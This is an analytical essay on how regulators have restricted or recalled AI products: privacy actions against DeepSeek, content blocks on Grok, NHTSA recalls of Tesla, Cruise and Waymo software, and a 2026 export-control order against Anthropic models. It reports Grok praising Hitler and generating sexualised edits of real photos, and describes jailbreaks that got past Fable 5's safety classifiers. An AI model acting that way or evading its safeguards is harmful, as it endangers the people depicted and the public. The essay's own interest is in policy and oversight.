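The Garante called this limitation "definitive" although it was still investigating, and the order did not list any steps that would end it. OpenAI had received a list of steps and a deadline within two weeks. An order without a list is much harder to work with for a company that wants to comply, though DeepSeek had already said that it did not plan to enter Italy. DeepSeek later corrected some of the faults, adding a European section to its privacy policy in February and appointing a representative in May, a week after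 the Greek authority had ordered it to. The ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026).

DeepSeek remained available in most of the rest of the EU, which has the same privacy law. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked the company to withdraw its apps from German stores or comply with the rules on sending data to China. When it did neither, the commissioner notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content. The notices were not binding, and both companies left the app in their stores. Christakis and Raj doubt the commissioner's legal argument, because European guidelines suggest that the rules on transfers abroad do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from its users. For aircraft, EASA would have settled such a question for all member states.

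DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025. It had no local representative, so the Personal Information Protection Commission first had to contact it by email. On 31 January the company admitted that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account. Fortune (2025) reported that the commission expected the corrections to take "a significant amount of time" and recommended a suspension in the meantime. DeepSeek agreed and withdrew its app from Korean app stores on 15 February, but it did not recall existing copies, so people who already had the app could keep using it.

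The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or asking for their consent. The data included the full text of prompts, which went to a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it needed the transfers for security and to improve the service, but the commission saw no need to send whole prompts for that, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), the company had by then added a way to opt out of training and a check on users' ages.

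The commission recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for the transfers, delete the prompts it had already sent and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Such a recommendation becomes binding, with the force of an order, only if the company accepts it within ten days. The company must then report on its progress within 60 days. DeepSeek's app returned to Korean stores on 28 April, 72 days after the withdrawal. An official said in Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* that the commission had not yet confirmed that the prompts had been deleted. Unlike an aircraft under a directive, DeepSeek could therefore return on a promise to comply, which the commission would check later. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

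Christakis and Raj attribute the difference between the two countries partly to the Korean commission's record of tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interests. They add that a dozen simultaneous inquiries may have overwhelmed a company with fewer than 200 employees. The form of the measures probably mattered too, because the Korean regulator did not restrict existing users and told the company exactly what to change.

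DeepSeek had published R1's weights, which stayed available for download throughout both measures. The Korean commission did not object. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*, the commission's chairman, Ko Hak-soo, said during the suspension that companies' use of open-source models in general was "something to be encouraged", provided that the authorities watched for security problems. This position is consistent for a privacy regulator, since a Korean company that runs R1 on its own servers sends no prompts to China. A regulator worried about the model's abilities would have had to treat the weights as the main problem.

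The measures' effect on DeepSeek's use is unclear. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, while its market share in Western countries stayed low. They attribute the low share to regulation. But Western users already had ChatGPT and its rivals, which could also explain it, and the app was never removed from German stores.

### Grok, July 2025 and January 2026

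Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. Users can address it in a post, and it replies in public. These public replies expose it to laws on online content that hardly affect private conversations with ChatGPT.

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler in a series of replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped it from replying in text. Four days later the company apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model. The change had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said these instructions had led Grok to echo extremist users. It removed them and published the new system prompt.

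According to xAI, the fault was in the instructions, not the underlying language model, and the speed of the repair supports this. But a model that praises Hitler when told to match the tone of a conversation has its own weakness, which a different prompt might expose again.

Turkey was the only country to block any of Grok's output that week. Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values in replies to Turkish users. On 9 July, at prosecutors' request, a court in Ankara ordered about 50 posts blocked. The rest of the service stayed available, so the court did not need to set conditions for its return. The order applied only to what Grok had already written, not to the instructions, which xAI was by then removing for its own reasons. It also shows how broad a content law can be, since Turkey makes it a crime to insult the president, which many other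 countries treat as ordinary political speech.

The second episode began in late December 2025, when X added a button for editing any picture on X with Grok. Users had Grok undress women in real photographs or put them in bikinis, and some of the images showed children. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government said this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also promised to block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal. Journalists who then tested the separate Grok app could still produce some of these images.

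Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. The Malaysian regulator had sent X and xAI two notices that month, and objected that the companies' replies relied mainly on user reports of abuse. It restored access on 23 January, after X introduced further safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February based on written commitments from X, and warned that it would block Grok again if the company broke them.

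European authorities opened investigations but left the service running. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok before adding it. Both investigations were still open when Indonesia lifted its block. In February the British and Irish data protection authorities began inquiries into the use of people's images. Ofcom said that the Online Safety Act did not cover every chatbot, and that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service as it could on X.

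### What privacy and content laws reach

| Measure | Trigger and evidence | Time to comply | Condition for return | Where the fault was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT: ban on processing data | A leak, press reports, OpenAI's terms | None | Seven steps by 30 April 2023 | Mostly the service; false statements came from the model |
| Italy, DeepSeek: ban on processing data | The company's reply and privacy policy | None | None stated | The service |
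| South Korea, DeepSeek: no new downloads | Answers from the company and an analysis of its data transfers | Agreed with the company | Compliance with Korean privacy law | The service |
| Turkey, Grok: block on about 50 posts | The posts | None | None, as the service stayed up | The instructions, according to xAI |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok: block on the chatbot | Images on X; in Malaysia, also the replies to two notices | None in Indonesia; about a week from the first notice in Malaysia | Safeguards in Malaysia, written commitments in Indonesia | The model's image editing and the way X offered it |

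These regulators moved about as fast as EASA did with the A320, because their evidence was easy to obtain. Anyone can read a privacy policy, and an unlawful image posted on X is itself evidence. Most of the faults were also in things a company can change in days or weeks (notices, data transfers, instructions and product features) rather than in the model weights.

Privacy law covers nearly every chatbot, because most process personal data, and it lets regulators stop a service entirely. But the order has to address a fault in how the company handles data. If a model were dangerous in some other way, a privacy regulator would need to find a privacy violation to suspend it, and would have to let it return once the company corrected that violation. Content law addresses a model's behavior more directly, but it mostly applies after someone has produced or published something illegal.

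The measures also apply only within the country that imposes them, so Italy could block DeepSeek for people in Italy but not in Germany. Even within the country, people can often get round a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be somewhere else. These limits matter a great deal if the danger is that someone will use a model to attack a computer network or make a weapon, because the attacker may be anywhere. They matter less for privacy, where each country is protecting its own residents.

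None of the laws used in these cases allows a regulator to act on a dangerous capability alone. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen more infectious might have a sound privacy policy and have produced no illegal content, so a privacy or content regulator would have no violation to cite until someone misused it. The EU has since adopted powers over models themselves in its AI Act. Before DeepSeek's app returned to Korean stores in April 2025, the commission examined where the company sent users' prompts, but its remit did not cover what R1 might help users do.

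## Driverless-car recalls: existing safety law applied to AI software

American vehicle safety law is closer to the aviation model than privacy law is, because it deals directly with dangerous behavior. It already covers products whose behavior comes from training, such as driverless cars, which use neural networks to recognize their surroundings and predict what other road users will do. If a car's software makes it drive past stopped school buses, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can treat that as a defect, as it would a weak brake hose.

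### What counts as a recall

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer must recall a vehicle or piece of equipment if it has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA stated in 2016 guidance that software counts as equipment. A defect can lie in how the product performs, so nobody has to find the faulty code or weights. No federal agency approves driving software before it goes on sale, so a recall may be the first time a regulator formally judges it.

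A maker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and fix the product for free. It must then file eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to the robotaxi company Waymo, sets out this reporting duty.

NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and demand data and documents. It usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which Chakraborty (2026) describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. Forcing a recall takes a long time, so NHTSA normally asks the maker to do one first. The maker normally agrees, which is why companies call most recalls voluntary. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after hearing its arguments, and the maker can contest the order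 in court.

Unlike a grounding, a recall generally allows owners to keep driving their cars, although a maker can advise them not to. The power to take driverless cars off the road belongs mainly to the states that license them.

Carmakers can now update a car's software wirelessly. If the update corrects a safety defect, it is legally a recall, even though no cars are returned. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the word anachronistic for such updates. But a recall requires the company to describe the defect publicly, count the affected cars and report how many have received the fix, duties OpenAI did not have when it changed GPT-4o.

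### Tesla: a fast remedy that may not have worked

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Its more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles city streets. Despite their names, both are driver-assistance systems, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

On 25 January 2023 NHTSA told Tesla it was concerned about how the test version, FSD Beta, behaved in four situations, and asked for a recall. The car might drive through an intersection on a yellow light that was about to turn red, pause too briefly at a stop sign, adjust its speed badly where the limit changed, or go straight on from a lane meant only for turning. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but decided on 7 February to recall all 362,758 affected vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), lists 18 warranty claims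 that might be related, and no known injuries or deaths. Tesla left the description of the cause blank. The remedy was an over-the-air update that Tesla expected to send in the following weeks.

Tesla's filing said the cars could "potentially infringe upon local traffic laws or customs". In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA wrote that the system might let a car "act unsafe around intersections". Owners then received a letter from Tesla, *Important Safety Recall*, which said the company had decided that a safety defect existed, even though Tesla had disputed this.

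A much larger recall followed in December. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021, after several Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it took over.

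Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. The recall's software update enlarged the warnings on some models and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate. It cited 20 crashes and concerns from its own tests of updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency also wanted to know why the recall did not include other updates Tesla had sent out that seemed to address the same problems.

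Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could not find a difference between the warnings drivers received before and after the update. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. Tesla had a reason to keep the remedy mild, since customers who pay for automation dislike repeated warnings.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation into FSD, covering 2.88 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights and changing into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Tesla had by then rebuilt much of FSD around neural networks, so the reports do not prove that the 2023 update failed. They do suggest that correcting one version's behavior at intersections through a recall offers little assurance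 about later versions.

### Cruise: the permit and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. She was seriously injured.

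Cruise met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed footage that ended when the car first stopped and did not mention that it had moved again. The department learned about the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate later found that staff had tried to play it in meetings with regulators over a poor internet connection, and had chosen to let it "speak for itself". More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings.

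On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, with immediate effect and no end date. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a human behind the wheel. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

The federal recall came on 7 November, after Cruise had lost its California permits. It covered 950 vehicles and changed how the software responded after a collision. The company estimated that, without the update, a similar response with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It said a car with the new software would have stayed where it was on 2 October.

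Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA had also omitted the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service in California.

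The California DMV's suspension of Cruise was closer to a grounding than anything NHTSA did to Tesla. The DMV could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. As in aviation, the regulator depended on the maker for evidence, since the best record of the faulty manoeuvre, which lasted a few seconds, was the car's own video. The DMV suspended Cruise three weeks after the crash but only 11 days after it had the full footage.

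### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, operates driverless taxis. American states generally require traffic to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October on the basis of one media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) states that other incidents of this kind were likely because Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. As with the A320, a single event raised a question about the whole fleet.

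NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this behavior before the release. Similarly, OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had each looked harmless individually.

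Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district in Texas had counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA's defects office in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked whether the company had complied, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall.

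According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined to suspend service but agreed to the recall. It filed the recall report on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car had received the update. The report listed 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo had no owners to notify, because it owned every car. The recall therefore changed nothing on the road, but it put the fault, remedy and completion date on public record, so the agency could later hold the company to what it had reported.

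NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. The remedy, an update to the car's own software, covered only part of the system that decided whether the car would move, and could not be expected to prevent a remote worker's mistake.

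On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after the company said the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also notes that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public.

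Waymo issued more recalls in 2026, and in two of them it restricted its cars before it had a permanent fix. On 20 April an empty car slowed for a flooded 40-mile-an-hour road but drove in. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from using fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA accepted the filing but told Waymo that it still had to describe the final remedy. In June the company recalled 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed construction zones on freeways, and restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles twice in one day, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped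 when police signalled by hand.

### Checking that a learned behavior has gone

An airline mechanic can confirm that a computer no longer runs L104. NHTSA can confirm just as easily that a car has new software, but this doesn't show whether the car will drive safely. Tesla had sent the Autopilot remedy to 1,821,966 cars, about 90% of those recalled, by 1 May 2024, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). The *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the figure at 2,007,492, or almost 99%. Both figures count cars that were sent the remedy, but NHTSA doubted the remedy itself.

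The natural check is to compare incidents per mile before and after the update. Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, in which its cars drove roughly 14 million miles, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. An unchanged Waymo fleet would therefore have had only a 5% chance of driving 3.6 million miles without a citation, a distance it would cover in under two weeks at two million miles a week.

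Rarer harms take far longer to rule out. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that it was safer than average. That would take more than two years at Waymo's 2025 pace. Cruise estimated one dangerous response per 10 million to 100 million miles, so a road test would have to cover 30 million to 300 million miles. The company had driven only about five million without a driver, so it had to rely on re-creating the crash and similar situations in simulation.

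The result also depends on whether one counts citations or violations. Waymo acknowledged 12 citations, while schools in Austin and Atlanta together recorded 25 violations. The first event Waymo linked to the fault brought no citation. Miles are also a poor measure of exposure, because a car can break this law only when it meets a stopped school bus, and Waymo's months without a citation included the summer holidays. Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be more informative.

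Tesla's data are also incomplete, because the company mostly learns of a crash automatically only if airbags or similar devices go off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Most rival makers rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so comparisons between companies are unreliable too. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that the agency therefore examined individual crashes, using video and data logs where it could, rather than relying on a simple comparison of crash rates. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with good enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

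NHTSA can also test cars with the old and new software in the same situation, as it did with Tesla's warnings. This requires far fewer miles of driving than waiting for incidents, but it covers only the situations the testers think of. A test of whether a Waymo waits for a school bus might well have missed the remote worker's wrong answer.

Some remedies appear to have worked, or at least were followed by fewer complaints. Drivers of 2021 and 2022 Teslas reported that their cars braked suddenly for no reason, and Tesla sent out updates in February and March 2022. Reported incidents had fallen to 45 a year by 2024, then fell to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records that the agency closed the case in June 2026 without a recall, more than four years after opening it. Fading publicity may explain part of the fall, since the agency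 noticed that complaints had risen around news reports and its own announcements.

NHTSA also closed an inquiry into a Tesla feature that lets owners summon a parked car by phone. It had identified 159 incidents, including 97 crashes but no injuries, in millions of uses. Tesla sent six updates during the inquiry, one of which added object detection from a separate neural network. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) gives the low number and severity of incidents as the reason for closing the inquiry, and states that the closure is not a finding that no defect exists.

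Frequent updates complicate longer investigations, because the product changes while NHTSA studies it. In October 2024 the agency began examining whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras' view. By the time it moved to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it had linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to the problem. The agency will assess Tesla's changes to the detection system as well as the original fault (NHTSA, 2026).

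### What carries over to language models

Vehicle law shows that a regulator can order or negotiate a fix for trained software without understanding its weights. But NHTSA has advantages that a regulator of language models would lack. A car has one task, and traffic law already defines many of the ways to do it badly, such as failing to wait for a stopped school bus. A general-purpose model can write code, discuss an illness and comfort a lonely person, and no law limits how much it may flatter its users. An update that improves one of these uses may damage another that nobody tested.

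Outsiders can also see failures on the road more easily. Bus cameras, police officers and the school district all caught Waymo's errors, whereas only the user and the company may have a record of a harmful conversation. A company can count conversations as Waymo counts miles, but an average over millions of ordinary chats would be a poor measure of how a model responds to the few people who are in crisis or trying to build a weapon. Some of those people will also search for a jailbreak. Waymo's past failure rate is a better guide to its future one than a chatbot's is, because school bus drivers do not try to fool its cars.

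A car has a registered owner, and its maker normally remains responsible for recalls after selling it. This is how NHTSA knows that almost 24,000 Teslas had not received the Autopilot remedy two years later. A hosted model resembles Waymo's fleet, since one company controls every copy. But other companies may build products on it with their own instructions and tools, and if a fault arises from the combination, it is unclear who should file the recall. When a model's weights have been downloaded, there is no register of the copies.

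## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were released, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to them. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone, and most users did not get access back until 1 July. The department was acting on what the models might help an attacker do, a risk that privacy law had given regulators no way to address. It used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad.

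The government never published its order, though Bloomberg did four days later. Most accounts of how officials reached the decision come from unnamed people on one side or the other, and the accounts conflict on some important points.

### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic offered it only to organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted partners look for flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safety classifiers blocked requests that might help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a jailbreak that got slightly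 past them would still not produce anything dangerous.

Both models came out on Tuesday 9 June. In the weeks before, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and heard no objection.

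The government already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating it a "supply chain risk". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report of a later dispute over who would get Mythos. The administration had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

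Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 after the launch. Its researchers found a way past some of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

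US officials and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. Officials say they spent hours, starting early in the day, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without describing the threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), an official claims that the company said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic replies that there was no retreat, that executives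 were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Both accounts say that the government asked Anthropic to take the models down and that Anthropic did not, but they differ on how long the company had and how much it knew. The difference matters for judging the order, because a company can hardly fix a fault nobody has described to it. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, and according to Politico, Amodei argued in his calls with officials that it was narrow. So Anthropic probably knew roughly what worried the government, even if nobody had given it the details.

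Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 pm Anthropic had taken both models offline, while its less powerful models stayed available. The order was formally a restriction that would have let Americans keep using Fable 5, but it became a withdrawal and a recall for every user in the world.

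### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend. More than 80 security executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without an agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. According to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

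Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let Anthropic supply the model without a licence to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies on it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but export controls govern who receives a product, and the government knew who would be using Mythos 5.

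On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. The company was still working with the government to return Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

### An export-control letter as a recall

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations, can impose a control quickly by telling a single company privately, by letter, that it now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect without the public comments that a new rule would normally require. The department has used them fairly regularly, mainly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in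 the world.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the text that Bloomberg published. Lutnick cited two provisions. The first concerns exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, although his letter also covered people from allied countries. The second allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power.

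It is doubtful whether either provision covers a chatbot. The regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable 5 user sends text to a data centre and gets text back, and never sees the weights or the source code. BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

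The government might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the regulations exclude compiled software from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though it can also be turned back into source code, with difficulty.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the government's legal framework plausible. The regulations define technology broadly enough that some of a model's dangerous answers might count as exports. But a ban on all access would then be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop those answers, and Anthropic and the government disagree about that. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives had thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote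 access. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor tool for a safety recall. It restricts who may receive a product, whereas an airworthiness directive addresses a defect in the product. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 online for Americans without fixing the bypass, and an American criminal could have used the bypass. Rozenshtein points out that the order also shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed for the repair. A licence requirement doesn't specify what a company must fix. Because the letter was private, other developers could not use it to check whether their own models had the same problem.

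### What the evidence showed

The main evidence was Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

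Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who received the report from Anthropic, thought it described ordinary defensive work. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she said that the researchers used code with known flaws and that getting the test scripts took several manual steps. She argued that people who defend computer networks need a model to do this kind of work every day.

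Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the bypass, because success at a task that even a small model can do doesn't show how much of Fable 5's greater ability the bypass had unlocked. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post gives no results from such a test. Fox Business reports the opposite, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, but it gives no test results either.

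The government offered several reasons for the order, mostly through unnamed officials. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he did not explain how. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, says that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Sacks wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. This reason concerns the government's readiness more than any fault in Fable 5.

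Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, which would be a much stronger reason for acting. But it was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that it followed an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such analysis was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department (S&P Global, 2026).

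Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and the new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were supposedly too weak for Fable 5 to stay online. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the researchers' view favourably, and it did not say whether they had reached it before or after the order. Even the best available safeguards can also be too weak for a model with these abilities.

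### Whether the order was justified

There is a reasonable case for the order. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the general public, so the safety of releasing Fable 5 depended on its safeguards, and outsiders got past some of them within about two days. The British AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which cites Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic maintains that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests, but officials had no way of knowing how soon somebody might.

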